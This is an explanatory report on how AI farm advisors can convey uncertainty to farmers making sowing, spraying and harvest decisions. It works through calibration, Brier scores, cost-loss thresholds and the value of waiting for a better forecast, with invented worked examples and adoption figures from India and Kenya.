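# How AI advisors should convey uncertainty to farmers making once-a-season decisions

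## Farm decisions made once a season, and the AI systems now asked about them

Farmers who depend on rain choose a sowing date before they know what weather will follow. Suppose a field has just had the first good rain of the season. The soil is moist, some neighbours have started sowing, and the farmer asks an AI advisor (a system that uses a language model to answer farm questions by text or voice) whether to sow today. If more rain comes within a week or so, sowing today will have been the better choice, because the crop gets a longer season. If two dry weeks come instead, the seed sprouts and the seedlings die. This is called a false onset, when early rain looks like the start of the season but is followed by a dry spell long enough to damage the crop.

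An advisor can't know today which of the two will happen, but it can give the farmer honest odds and perhaps help work out what they mean for this field and this household's money. Doing that well depends on both meteorology and psychology. Because the advisor is a language model, it also depends on whether the model's stated confidence matches how often it is right.

### What a farmer can take back

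An irreversible decision is one that the farmer cannot undo within the season, or can undo only with heavy losses. Planting is close to irreversible, because after a false onset the farmer can sow again only if there is seed to buy and enough season left. In SciDev.Net's *India’s AI monsoon predictions ‘inspire investment’* (2025), Arun Shanker, a plant physiologist at India's Central Research Institute for Dryland Agriculture, listed the consequences of a wrong early call as "seedling mortality, re-sowing costs, and lost season time". Waiting is much easier to reverse, since a farmer who holds off today can sow later in the week, though the soil dries and the season shortens with each day of delay. A farmer who treats the two choices as equally reversible will sow too readily.

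Spraying against a pest or disease is a smaller commitment. If rain soon afterwards washes the chemical off the leaves, the farmer loses a tank of product and a morning's work but can usually spray again. Spraying too late is harder to correct. Many fungicides protect healthy leaves but do little for infected ones, so a farmer who waits for a dry day may find that the disease has become established.

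Harvest is the hardest of the three decisions to reverse. Much of a year's income may lie in the open while the cut grain dries. A farmer with a barn or a mechanical dryer can save some of it in bad weather, but many have neither. In 60 Decibels' *Digital Green Farmer.Chat Study* (2025), a phone survey of people who use an AI advisor, a Kenyan man who wanted to make silage said he had learned that he must dry the grass for two or three days or it might rot. He therefore had to pick a cutting date that he expected to be followed by two or three dry days. Farmers can delay the decision for a while by leaving a ripe crop standing, but wind may flatten it, or the grain may sprout or drop.

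Farmers also get little chance to learn from these decisions, because someone who grows one rain-fed crop a year sees only one result a year from the sowing date. Suppose an advisor puts the chance of a damaging dry spell at 30% every season when the true chance is 50%. Over ten seasons, the farmer should see about five dry spells, while the advisor's figure implies three. But three or fewer will occur by chance in roughly one ten-year period out of six, so a badly wrong advisor could easily look right even to a farmer who kept careful notes for ten years. Learning is harder still in practice because the seed, the field and the sowing date change from year to year.

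A forecaster who predicts tomorrow's rain gets 365 results a year. For seasonal decisions, the nearest substitute for that many results is to pool records from many places and years, which the operator of an AI advisor can do but a single farmer can't. Even then, the number of records overstates the evidence, because a thousand farmers who sow in the same district in the same week share the same weather and together provide little more than one independent result.

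### How to judge a forecast

A probability forecast gives the chance of a specific event at a specific place and time, such as a 30% chance that this village gets no useful rain in the next ten days. "It may turn dry" is not a probability forecast. Nobody could check it afterwards, because it fits any outcome.

The natural starting point for such a number is the base rate, which is how often the event has happened at this place and date in past years. Meteorologists call this climatology. If early June rain gave way to a ten-day dry spell in 9 of the last 30 years, the base rate is 30%. Forecasters also use past years as a baseline for rainfall amounts. *NAAS Bulletin 24 August 2026* (2026), published by Shanker's institute, ICAR-CRIDA, reports that on 29 May 2026 the India Meteorological Department forecast June–September rain at 90% of its long-period average, give or take 4%. That average,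 for 1971–2020, is 87 cm, so the forecast was about 78 cm.

The May forecast also illustrates lead time, the time between the issue of a forecast and the event it predicts. The lead time was a few days for the first rain in June and four months for the last rain in September. Forecasts generally become less accurate as lead time grows. The farmer with moist soil needs a forecast for one village over the next week or two, which a national total for four months can't provide. The same 78 cm could fall with or without a dry spell just after sowing.

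An advisor is well calibrated when events happen about as often as its stated probabilities imply. If it gives a 70% chance of follow-up rain on a hundred separate occasions, rain should follow on about 70 of them. Calibration is a property of the whole set of forecasts, so a single 70% forecast followed by no rain doesn't show that the advisor is poorly calibrated. That should happen three times in ten.

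Meteorologists use the Brier score, which grades each forecast by the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A 70% forecast gets (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it doesn't. The score is the average of these values over many forecasts, and lower is better.

The squaring has a useful consequence. If the true chance is q and the advisor states p, the expected score is

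(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first part is the penalty for stating a chance p that differs from the true chance q, and it is zero only when the two are equal. The second part comes from the weather, and no choice of p can reduce it. If the true chance is 70%, an honest forecast scores 0.21 on average and a forecast of 100% scores 0.30, where lower is better. An advisor that exaggerates to sound decisive will therefore score worse over time.

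But calibration alone is not enough. Two advisors might work through the same 100 seasons, 30 of which bring a damaging dry spell after the first rain. One gives the 30% base rate every year, while the other has a forecast that separates the safer years from the riskier ones.

| Advisor | Stated chance of a dry spell | Seasons with that forecast | Dry spells that followed | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
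| First | 30% | 100 | 30 | 0.21 |
| Second | 10% | 60 | 6 | 0.09 |
| Second | 60% | 40 | 24 | 0.24 |

Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first gives the farmer the same number every June, and so no reason to act differently from one year to the next. Someone who has farmed in the village for twenty years may already have a fair idea of that number. The second gives the farmer a reason to sow in some years and to consider waiting in others.

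The two advisors differ in skill, which is how much better a forecast scores than a simple reference such as the base rate. The second advisor averages 0.15 over the 100 seasons against 0.21 for the first, an improvement of 29%. It scored worse in the 40 risky years, at 0.24, because those years were close to a coin toss. The first advisor's 30% forecast would have scored 0.33 in the same years. The base rate is still useful to a newcomer, or to someone whose memory gives one terrible year too much weight.

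### Doubt about the weather and doubt about the answer

Suppose the farmer grows rice, and the advisor replies that there is a 30% chance of a damaging dry spell and that the crop will need its first urea, 60 kg per hectare, 21 days after transplanting. Both statements are uncertain, but for different reasons. The 30% is a weather probability, and the weather would be just as uncertain if the advisor never made a mistake. The urea dose is either right or wrong for that district, so the uncertainty is about confidence in the answer, meaning how likely the AI's own statement is to be correct.

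The doubt about the advisor is substantial. The urea example comes from *Fine-tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory*, by Singh, Ganesh and colleagues (2026) at Digital Green, the non-profit behind the Farmer.Chat advisor. They warn that language models can produce believable but wrong pesticide doses, planting times and disease names. On questions from Bihar in India, GPT-4o Mini, a small OpenAI model, gave only 26% of the facts that experts had put in the reference answers. Extra training on expert-checked facts raised that to 50%. These figures measure omissions more than false statements. The model dates from 2024 and is well behind the best models of late 2026, but Digital Green's *Cultivating the Future* (2026) describes fine-tuning models of this class for the live service.

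When pairs of Digital Green's reviewers scored the same answers independently, Singh and colleagues found that they agreed more than 90% of the time on quantities such as doses, but less often on matters such as timing relative to local conditions. The paper treats much of this disagreement as legitimate regional difference. If so, competent agronomists with the same forecast may disagree about whether to sow today, and an advisor that answers that question as firmly as one about fertilizer overstates what anyone knows.

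The two doubts call for different responses from the farmer. A 32-year-old man in the 60 Decibels survey said he confirms Farmer.Chat's recommendations with the agrovet, the local farm supply shop, before he applies them. This is a sensible way to check a dose, but the agrovet can't settle whether it will rain; only time or a better forecast can. An advisor that replies "I'm 70% sure you should sow" combines the two doubts, so the farmer can't tell whether to wait a few days or ask somebody else.

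A weather probability from an AI advisor can be doubtful both because the weather is uncertain and because the advisor may have the wrong figure. The advisor may fetch the forecast for the wrong district, or produce a plausible percentage without consulting a forecast. A 30% taken from this morning's local forecast deserves more trust than a 30% the language model generates from general information about June weather, but the two look identical on a farmer's phone.

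### Who uses AI farm advisors, and for what

By late 2026, AI farm advice had moved well past the pilot stage, above all in India. In the state of Maharashtra, farmers and field staff downloaded the MahaVISTAAR chatbot more than 3 million times within a few months, according to the World Bank's *Small AI Transforms Farming in India* (2026). Users ask about pests, market prices and local weather by voice or text and get short answers with sources. Kerala is building a similar platform, KATHIR, meant to advise farmers on when to sow, irrigate and harvest. The Bank supports both projects and describes them favorably, and the download count doesn't show how many people use MahaVISTAAR regularly.

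The national government launched its own service, Bharat-VISTAAR, in February 2026, in Hindi and English and with a voice line for people without smartphones. In November Telangana moved to offer it in Telugu, according to the newspaper Andhrajyothy's *ఏఐ ఆధారిత వ్యవసాయ సేవలకు ‘భారత్‌ విస్తార్‌’* (2026). A minister told parliament that the service had handled more than 7.2 million queries from just over 300,000 farmers by mid-August, according to IndiAgri's *AI reaches over 5.28 crore farmers, but Centre yet to assess impact* (2026). That is about 24 queries per farmer in six months, which seems high, so the count of farmers may be too low. *How Bharat-VISTAAR Is Connecting 140M+ Farmers to Smarter Agriculture* (2026), from the government's policy think tank NITI Aayog, puts India's landowning farmers at about 110 million, so the 140 million in its title can hardly be a count of users.

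Farmer.Chat had passed one million users across India, Kenya, Ethiopia, Nigeria and Brazil by February 2026, by Digital Green's count. Rural Voice's *Digital Green's AI Farming Assistant Crosses 10 Lakh Users* later gave one million (ten lakh) for India alone. Published query totals range from 1.5 million across four countries in Singh and colleagues to over 3 million in India according to Rural Voice and over 10 million in Devex's *AI for agriculture*. Different cut-off dates probably explain part of the gap. Cost helps explain the growth, as Digital Green puts in-person advice at up to 3,300 rupees per farmer a year and Farmer.Chat at 33. Indian users have been moving from typing to speech and photographs, so an advisor will often have to convey a probability aloud. GSMA's *Agronomic advisory enhanced by AI* describes how Farmerline's Darli AI already works in Africa over a toll-free phone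 line in local languages.

Some of the largest figures for AI use in farming count services other than chatbots that advise on farm decisions. Kisan e-Mitra, an Indian government chatbot, had answered 9.3 million queries by December 2025, according to the Press Information Bureau's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Transforming Indian Agriculture* (2026), but it covers government schemes such as credit and crop insurance. IndiAgri credits AI-based weather advisories with reaching 52.8 million farmers, and text messages went to 38 million of them in 2025. Both the advisories and the messages rely on AI models that predict the weather and don't converse with farmers.

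The best evidence of what people do with the answers comes from the Kenyan survey, for which 60 Decibels interviewed 450 Farmer.Chat users in July and August 2025, chosen at random from Digital Green's records. Two-thirds said they had acted or made a decision on the farm because of a reply. Among those who described it, 27% had chosen a crop at planting, 23% had dealt with pests and 12% had made a decision based on the weather. The categories don't isolate sowing dates, but some users clearly ask about timing. One man had asked for the right day to put manure on his coffee, and a 40-year-old woman said the app helped her see when the weather was best for planting. The sample is not typical of smallholders, since half had been to a university or polytechnic.

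Of these farmers, 82% called the recommendations very trustworthy, and 83% said they had become much more confident in their farming decisions. That second share was 79% among those who had applied none of the advice and 85% among those who had applied all of it, so most of the confidence can't have come from watching the advice work. The survey relied on the farmers' own reports of their season and did not test whether the advice was correct.

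A randomized trial of Farmer.Chat in Kenya, *Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI* (2025), should provide firmer evidence. Researchers led from the International Food Policy Research Institute are running it until March 2027. In India, the minister who gave parliament the usage figures also said that the government had not specifically assessed AI's effect on farming.

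## At what probability the decision changes: planting, spraying and harvest

A 30% chance of a dry spell is a good reason for some farmers to delay planting but not for others, depending on what they would lose in a dry spell and what they would lose by waiting. Each farmer has an action threshold, the probability of bad weather or disease at which the better choice switches from one action to another. An advisor that doesn't know this threshold can't help the farmer decide what to do, even if its forecast is accurate.

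### The cost-loss rule

Meteorologists find the threshold with a very simple model. Suppose bad weather would cost a farmer an amount L, and the farmer can prevent the whole loss by paying C beforehand. Protecting costs C whatever the weather does. Not protecting costs L if the bad weather comes and nothing if it doesn't, so at a probability p of bad weather it costs pL on average. Protection is the cheaper choice when

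C < pL, which is the same as p > C/L.

Palmer and Richardson's *Decisions, decisions…!* gives an example in which a precaution costs a tenth of the loss it would prevent, so the user should act whenever the probability of that loss exceeds 10%. When the probability is just above 10%, about nine in ten precautions will turn out to have been unnecessary, but taking them is still right.

The American meteorologist J. C. Thompson proposed this version in 1950 and called it "the principle of calculated risk", according to Wilks in *Probability Forecasting, Quantitative Decision Modeling, and the Economic Value of Forecasts*. Anders Ångström and E. G. Bilham had each built something similar in 1922 for yes-or-no forecasts. Ångström was better known for his work on radiation, and few people had heard of his forecasting papers until *Anders Angstrom and his early papers on probability forecasting*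 (Liljas and Murphy, 1994) described them. By then, Allan Murphy had spent decades developing the cost-loss model and using it to measure the value of forecasts.

Few farm precautions prevent the whole loss, so a more general form is useful. Let a be what the cautious choice costs the farmer if the weather stays good, and b what it gains, after paying for it, if the weather turns bad. Caution pays on average when pb is larger than (1 − p)a, which puts the threshold at

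p* = a / (a + b).

With full protection, a is C and b is L − C, so the formula reduces to C/L. Richardson derives an equivalent expression in *Predictability and economic value* and interprets it as the cost of acting divided by the part of the loss that acting can prevent.

A plain "rain" or "no rain" forecast also fails many users, because whoever issues it has already picked one threshold for everybody. Wilks gives an invented set of calibrated forecasts in which bad weather comes 30% of the time. A farmer who can prevent a $400 loss for $40 has a threshold of 10%. On Wilks's frequencies, precautions and losses together cost this farmer about $28 per occasion if the farmer uses the probabilities. Protecting every time, with no forecast, costs $40, which is still less than the $47 it costs to follow a forecaster who warns only when bad weather is at least as likely as not.

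Richardson found the same pattern in real forecasts from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, for rain five days ahead in the winter of 2001–02. The yes-or-no forecasts had no value for users whose C/L was below 0.2 or above 0.6, while the probabilities were useful across a much wider range of C/L. The rule assumes calibrated probabilities, since a farmer who acts at 10% gains nothing from a forecast of 10% if the event happens only 3% of the time. Wilks reports, citing Murphy, that probabilities keep their advantage over yes-or-no forecasts even when calibration is imperfect, unless the forecasts are quite poor.

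### Planting: two neighbours and a 22% forecast

The planting, spraying and harvest examples below use invented figures. Suppose sowing now nets a farmer $500 a hectare if the rain continues and $100 if a dry spell follows and kills the seedlings. Waiting two weeks nets $380 either way, because the crop gets a shorter season but escapes the dry spell. Waiting therefore loses the farmer $120 if the rain continues and gains $280 if the dry spell comes. It earns more on average when the chance of a dry spell is above a threshold of 120/(120 + 280), or 30%.

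That figure suits a risk-neutral farmer, one who cares only about average income over many seasons. A household that lives on the crop can't consider only the average, because one $100 season may mean selling the ox or taking a child out of school. A common way to represent this is logarithmic utility, in which equal percentage changes in income matter equally, so a fall from $500 to $250 hurts as much as a fall from $250 to $125.

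For a farmer with one hectare and other income w, the threshold is the p at which sowing and waiting have the same expected utility:

(1 − p) ln(w + 500) + p ln(w + 100) = ln(w + 380).

Solving for p gives

p* = ln[(w + 500)/(w + 380)] / ln[(w + 500)/(w + 100)].

For a farmer with no other income, this is 0.274/1.609, or about 17%. For a farmer with $1,000 a year from a job or a shop, it is about 27%, close to the risk-neutral figure.

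If the forecast is 22%, sowing today is worth $412 on average to both farmers. But the farmer with no other income would accept as little as a guaranteed $351 instead of that gamble, and so should wait, which is worth $380. The neighbour with $1,000 from elsewhere would want at least $401, and so should sow. Although the two have the same soil, seed and forecast, advising both to sow would be wrong for the farmer with no other income.

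Richardson thinks that most users of forecasts are probably averse to risk in this way. *The Potential Economic Benefits of Improvements in Weather Forecasting* (Thompson, 1972), a report for NASA, similarly argues that people with limited capital will protect themselves more often than the simple rule requires, because a run of losses could ruin them before their results average out. Thompson therefore lowered each threshold to the bottom of a 95% confidence range around the forecast. For 36-hour rain forecasts in Seattle, a user with a C/L of 0.40 would then act at a probability of 0.25.

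Both methods use a convention to decide how far to lower the threshold. Thompson called his 95% arbitrary, and a farmer's dislike of risk need not follow a logarithm. The case for lowering the threshold at all is stronger, but it holds only where the cautious choice is safe. A late crop has its own risk, because the rains may stop before the grain fills. If the $380 were also uncertain, a risk-averse farmer would have less reason to prefer it.

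Farmers can also sow part of a field now and the rest later, an option that a model with two actions leaves out. At a probability of 22%, the farmer with no other income does best by sowing a little over a third of the hectare now and the rest in two weeks. The neighbour with outside income still does best by sowing all of it now.

### Waiting for the next forecast

So far the farmer has had to choose today between sowing and waiting two weeks. In practice, the farmer can also wait a week and reconsider.

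Suppose the risk of a dry spell is 25% today. That is below the 30% threshold, so a risk-neutral farmer would sow now, which is worth $400 on average, rather than wait two weeks, which is worth $380. But a better forecast is due in a week. There is a 2/3 chance that it will put the risk at 5% and a 1/3 chance that it will put it at 65%. These average out at 25%, as they must if today's forecast is calibrated. Sowing a week late nets $20 less than sowing now, which leaves $480 with good rain and $80 with a dry spell.

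If next week's forecast turns out to be 5%, the farmer sows and makes 0.95 × 480 + 0.05 × 80 = $460 on average. If it is 65%, sowing would make only $220, so the farmer holds off for the second week and takes the $380. Seen from today, looking again next week is worth

2/3 × 460 + 1/3 × 380 = $433.

Waiting is $33 better than sowing today, even though the risk is below the threshold. This $33, the value of waiting, is what the farmer gains by delaying an irreversible decision until better information arrives, minus the cost of the delay.

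Economists trace the idea to Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*. Fisher (1997) restates it in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, using the example of a tract of land that its owner can develop now or later but can never restore. He compares two owners. One will learn the benefits of each use before making the later choice, while the other makes that choice now, based on the average of the possible outcomes. The first owner does at least as well on average, because he can pick the better use once he knows the benefits. The difference between the two owners' average results is the option value, which is lost if the land is developed today.

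For the farmer, that difference is $53. Someone who waits a week would get $433 with the new forecast, but $380 if they still had to decide on the old 25%. The delay itself costs $20, leaving a net gain of $33. *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) separates the two amounts. Arrow and Fisher's measure is the value of learning for someone who has already decided to wait, here the $53. A later measure, from the economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, is the net gain from being able to postpone, here the $33. Fisher had treated the measures as equivalent, which is true when waiting would be the better choice even without news, but here waiting without news would lose $20. Advice on a sowing date should use the net figure.

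Even a wealthy, risk-neutral farmer should wait for this forecast, because every figure in the calculation is a plain average. Fisher likewise points out that the theory doesn't depend on risk aversion.

The OECD explains that option value arises only when there is uncertainty, an irreversible step, and a chance to learn more before taking it. If no better forecast is coming, waiting a week only costs the farmer $20, so sowing today is right. Sowing today is also right if the new forecast will hardly differ from the old one. For example, if next week's figure is equally likely to be 20% or 30%, waiting for it is worth $390, compared with $400 for sowing now.

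A closing sowing window has the same effect. If a week's delay cost more than $70 a hectare instead of $20, the farmer should sow today even with a good forecast on the way. Delay could cost that much where the soil dries fast or the season is short. On the last workable sowing date, the farmer no longer has the option to wait.

An advisor that applied the cost-loss rule separately each day would miss the value of waiting for the next forecast. *Decide Now or Wait for the Next Forecast?* (Jewson, Scher and Messori, 2020) extends the rule to include that value. In one example, a farmer choosing a crop for April can buy seed cheaply in February or wait for the March seasonal forecast. The method needs two probabilities that ordinary forecasts leave out: the chance that the next forecast will be bad enough to make the user act, and the chance of bad weather if that forecast isn't bad enough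 to do so.

They tried the method on 2,500 simulated pairs of forecasts. It clearly beat applying the simple rule on both days when late protection cost a tenth of the possible loss, but the two did equally well when late protection cost half the loss or more. The simulation also overstates the benefit of waiting, because its second forecast had half the typical error of the first, and the researchers note that real one-day and two-day temperature forecasts are much closer in accuracy. The operator of an AI advisor could estimate both numbers from an archive of past forecasts and outcomes, but a farmer could not.

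Researchers can also misjudge which steps are final. *Value of Weather Information* (1984), a study of how fruit growers protect orchards against frost, reports that growers decided repeatedly through the night whether to protect, whereas the model of their decision included only one irreversible commitment early on. The researchers then began changing the model to fit. Even when the model is right, an advisor can't rely on one threshold per crop. When Wilks and a colleague modelled irrigation of a lettuce crop over 62 days, the chance of rain at which irrigating stopped being worthwhile changed with the date, the soil moisture and the forecast for the following day.

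### Spraying: the chance of disease and the chance of rain

Suppose a disease outbreak would cost a farmer $300 a hectare, and a $60 spray would prevent 70% of that loss. The spray saves $210 if the outbreak comes, so spraying is worthwhile when the probability of an outbreak is above 60/210, or 29%. Dividing by the full $300 would give a threshold of 20%, and the farmer would spray too often.

Rain soon after spraying raises the threshold. If there is a 30% chance of rain that halves the spray's effect, the spray is on average 85% as effective (0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5). The expected saving falls to $178.50 and the threshold rises to 34%. If the rain were certain, the threshold would be 57%. This calculation assumes that rain and disease are unrelated, which is often wrong because many fungi spread in wet weather. A wet forecast may therefore raise both the chance of an outbreak and the threshold,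 and the advisor has to update both.

The threshold here applies to the chance of a damaging outbreak, which no weather forecast provides directly. Plant pathologists build disease-risk models that turn temperature, humidity and crop stage into a warning, but somebody still has to combine that warning with the base rate of damaging outbreaks in the area to get a probability.

If a model gives a warning in 80% of seasons with an outbreak and 20% of seasons without one, a warning is four times as likely in an outbreak season. By Bayes's theorem, a warning therefore multiplies the odds of an outbreak by four, and the absence of a warning divides them by four. If outbreaks occur in 5% of seasons, the odds are 1 to 19, and a warning raises them to 4 to 19, a probability of 17%.

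| Base rate of outbreaks | Chance after a warning | Chance without a warning | Better choice at a 29% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 17% | 1% | Never spray |
| 40% | 73% | 14% | Spray only after a warning |
| 70% | 90% | 37% | Always spray |

The model is equally accurate in all three rows, but it changes the farmer's decision only in the middle one. Jonathan Yuen and Gareth Hughes argued in *Bayesian analysis of plant disease prediction* (2002) that where a disease is very rare or very common, even a decent forecast may not shift the probability enough to change what a grower does. An AI advisor that passes on a "high risk" warning without the base rate will persuade farmers in low-disease districts to buy sprays they don't need.

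Wheat growers in the United States face this problem with Fusarium head blight, a fungal disease that shrivels the grain and leaves toxins in it. University plant pathologists run an online tool that maps the risk as low, medium or high from recent weather. A farmer whose threshold for spraying is 29% can't act on "medium" without knowing what probability it stands for. The risk also depends on the field, because wheat sown into maize stubble, where the fungus survives the winter, has a higher base rate of disease than wheat sown on clean ground. The farmer has little time to wait and check the map again, because the fungicide works best in the few days around flowering.

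### Harvest, and the raisin growers of California

Harvest can fit the original rule almost exactly. If a farmer's grain is ripe but damp, cutting it now means paying $25 a tonne to dry it. Leaving it to dry in the field costs nothing if the weather holds, but rain would lower the grade and take $80 a tonne off the price. The threshold is a 25/80, or 31%, chance of rain. If fuel prices pushed the cost of drying to $40, the threshold would be 50%. A farmer without access to a dryer has no C to put into the formula and can only choose which days to risk.

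Measured ratios are often much lower than these invented ones. Richardson lists published estimates of 0.03 for drying raisins and 0.02 to 0.05 for orchards, so those growers should protect their crop even when the chance of bad weather is only a few percent. In ABC30's *Rain Worries Local Growers*, David Sarabian, who had 500 acres of raisins in California, called rolling up the drying fruit "cheap insurance". His crew had started three weeks earlier, before anybody forecast rain. With a threshold of about 3%, the usual chance of rain at that time of year can be enough to justify starting early, and only a very confident forecast of dry weather would change the decision.

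California raisin growers dry their grapes in September and October, when rain can spoil the fruit. Lave (1963), in *The Value of Better Weather Information to the Raisin Industry*, calculated that a perfect forecast of rain three weeks ahead would be worth $90.95 an acre to a grower if no other grower received it. Multiplied by the number of bearing acres in 1960, that comes to $20.3 million.

Lave then explained why nobody should do that multiplication. If every grower has the forecast, more of the crop survives. But demand for raisins was inelastic (buyers take only a little more when the price drops), so the larger crop sells for less money in total. The growers' costs hardly change, so their combined profit falls, at least in the short run, although each of them would have gained from being the only one with the forecast. *The Value of Weather Information in Market Equilibrium* (Babcock,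 1990) reached a similar result in a more general model, and showed that farmers can lose even when better information doesn't increase the expected harvest.

The multiplied figure is still cited without the warning. *By the Numbers* (Barosh, 2025), a short piece from a research institute at Colorado State University, puts the value of forecasts to raisin growers at about $20 million in 1963 dollars, or $206 million today. Even the figure for a single grower is an upper limit, because it assumes a perfect forecast. Thompson's NASA report cites the meteorologist Edward Lorenz's view that a particular day's weather can be predicted at most a few weeks ahead.

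An AI advisor with a million users is much closer to Lave's case of the whole industry than to his case of a single grower. Its operator can't show that the product benefits farmers by multiplying one farmer's gain by the number of users, at least for crops sold in a market like the one for raisins. Some of the benefit goes to the people who buy the food. But grain saved from the rain still feeds households that eat most of what they grow, whatever happens to the price.

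Grain prices also affect the individual threshold. Rain that ruins the neighbours' crops raises the price of the surviving grain, so a farmer who protected against it gains more than a calculation using last year's price would show. This effect shrinks as more farmers in the district follow the same advice.

### What the advisor has to ask

Growers' decisions can depend on insurance deadlines as well as prices and forecasts. In ABC30's *Valley raisin industry 'hit hard' by late summer storm*, Charles Salmon, chairman of the Raisin Bargaining Association, estimated that 60,000 to 70,000 tons of California grapes were on the ground when the rain hit. Growers knew the storm was coming but had hurried to put fruit down the week before because an insurance deadline fell on 20 September. Many of them presumably thought missing the deadline would be worse than the rain. Salmon added that labor was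 extremely hard to find the day before he spoke, so the cost of protecting a crop can jump when many growers try to do it at once.

Only the farmer knows facts like these, and a conversation by phone leaves room for a handful of questions. For a sowing decision the useful ones are roughly these:

- If the first sowing fails, do you have seed, or money for seed, to sow again?
- How late can you still sow, and what do you usually lose by sowing two weeks late?
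- If this crop did badly, what else would the household live on, and is the crop insured?
- How much land would you sow at once?

For spraying, the advisor needs the price of the product, the crop's variety and growth stage, and whether the disease has damaged crops in that field before. For harvest, it needs information on whether a dryer or covered store is available this week and how much the buyer deducts for wet grain.

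The answers can change the threshold considerably. In the planting example, if spare seed raised the result of a false onset from $100 to $200, the risk-neutral threshold would rise from 30% to 40%. If waiting netted $420 instead of $380, the threshold would drop to 20%. With more land, more of the household's income depends on one planting date, so the threshold for the farmer with $1,000 of other income falls from about 27% with one hectare to 25% with two.

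The advisor often won't get all the answers, but it doesn't always need them. It can calculate the threshold for the most and least cautious plausible cases, then check whether the forecast falls between them. Suppose it knows only that waiting nets $350 to $420 a hectare, and nothing about the household. The threshold could be as low as 11%, for a farmer with no other income who loses little by waiting, or as high as 38%, for a risk-neutral farmer who loses more. If the forecast is 5% or 50%, the advisor can give its advice without asking anything else, but if it is 22%, the advisor should ask about other income first.

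Farmers who can't put figures on any of this may still be able to say what they would do. Richardson points out that users need only know which outcomes they prefer, not the costs, and suggests that preferences may be easier to obtain. His method offers people a choice between a certain result and a gamble, and varies the odds. For sowing, an advisor might ask, "Think of ten seasons that start like this one. If two of them turned dry after sowing, would you sow now or wait? And if it were three?" The probability at which the farmer switches from sowing to waiting is the threshold, and it already reflects their debts, school fees and dislike of risk. The answer may vary, especially after a bad year, so the advisor should treat it as a rough figure.

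If the farmer can't answer that either, the advisor can use typical local costs, as long as it states them: "This assumes that sowing two weeks late costs you about a quarter of your profit." The farmer can then correct the assumption, which is easier than coming up with a number.

Small errors in the threshold do little harm on average. At a 28% risk, two points below the risk-neutral threshold, sowing is worth $388 a hectare and waiting $380, so choosing to wait loses only $8. Large errors do more harm, such as using a wealthy farmer's threshold for someone who has nothing else to live on. A short delay can be worthwhile if a new forecast or a missing fact could change the decision. At $20 a week, waiting a day costs about $3 a hectare, which is a small cost if the farmer uses the day to check whether the dealer still has seed.

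## Where the AI should get its weather probability

A farmer's action threshold is of little use without a trustworthy probability to compare with it. The evidence favors having the advisor look up that probability in a weather forecasting system that researchers have checked against past seasons, rather than having the language model work it out itself.

### Retrieving a probability instead of generating one

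Language models are better at reading weather data than at predicting the weather. *Zephyrus* (2025) tested five of them, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2, with software tools for querying weather data. They correctly answered 76% to 91% of the easy questions, most of which involved simple data analysis. All five failed completely at forecasting the global climate over three months.

In *AgentCaster*, Chen (2025) had language models draw the areas of the United States at risk of tornadoes over the next day or so, on each of 40 days in March and April 2025. Each day, the models could consult any of 3,625 forecast maps. The official human forecasters did much better than the models, which tended to exaggerate the risk and put it in the wrong place. The models' training data ended before March 2025, and models trained since then would probably do better. But an August 2026 review by Xu, Tang and colleagues,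 *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, still found no good evidence that language models extend a series of numbers more accurately than specialized forecasting models. It cites an experiment in which removing the language model from several forecasting systems left their accuracy unchanged or improved it.

Even a language model that forecast well would be hard to check. The rainy season starts once a year, so a fair test needs decades of past seasons, and the model's training data may include accounts of the weather in those seasons. Xu and colleagues call this problem parametric leakage. AI weather models can also be trained on past weather, but for most of them the training records start in 1979, so researchers can test those models on earlier years against old rain-gauge readings.

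Once the advisor has retrieved a probability, the language model should report it unchanged. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) found that language models describe likelihoods in words consistently but with poor calibration. The study's scoring also penalized models for avoiding extreme words, so it may overstate the problem. Still, reporting the original figure avoids the risk, whatever words go with it.

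### How forecasters get a probability, and how far ahead it is useful

A weather model starts from an estimate of the atmosphere's current state, and small errors in that estimate grow as the forecast looks further ahead. Forecasters therefore run the model many times, with slightly different starting conditions or random variations inside the model, and call the set of runs an ensemble. If 18 of 30 runs contain a ten-day dry spell, the raw probability of one is 60%.

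The share of forecast runs that predict a dry spell needs checking before anyone sends it to a farmer as a probability. All the runs may share the same flaws, in which case they can agree with one another and still be wrong. If dry spells occur only 20% of the time when the raw figure is 35%, a farmer who delays sowing whenever the risk is above 30% will wait when sowing was the better choice. Forecasters can correct the error by comparing past forecasts with what happened and adjusting the probabilities to match.

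*Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (Masiwal, Aitken and colleagues, 2026) is the most relevant test of AI weather models for sowing. It compared how well six AI models and the conventional physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts predicted the date of monsoon onset in different parts of India. Forecasts started twice a week from early May, as they would in a working service, so the test could reveal both premature predictions and missed onsets. In the country's core monsoon zone, for onsets up to 15 days away, most models' predictions were about two days closer to the actual date than the historical average was. At 16 to 30 days, most did no better than the average, although a few had some skill up to about three weeks ahead.

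The 2025 season shows the same decline for two of the AI weather models, AIFS from the European Centre and NeuralGCM from Google:

| Onset forecasts for the core monsoon zone, 2025 | Historical average date | AIFS | NeuralGCM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error, 1–15 days ahead | 6.0 days | 2.3 days | 2.5 days |
| Average error, 16–30 days ahead | 6.0 days | 6.8 days | 4.9 days |
| False alarm rate, 1–15 days ahead | 17.5% | 3.8% | 8.2% |
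| False alarm rate, 16–30 days ahead | 28.6% | 34.0% | 29.9% |

A false alarm here is a predicted onset that was wrong by more than three days in the shorter window, or more than five in the longer one. It is the costly error for a farmer who sows too early because of it.

The best models have almost no skill at predicting ordinary weekly rainfall three weeks ahead, so any skill at predicting onset that early is surprising. Masiwal and colleagues explain that onset is part of a change in winds across a whole continent, which is easier to predict than a single storm. Choosing a day to spray or cut grain depends on single storms, so for those decisions a farmer should rely on forecasts for the next several days.

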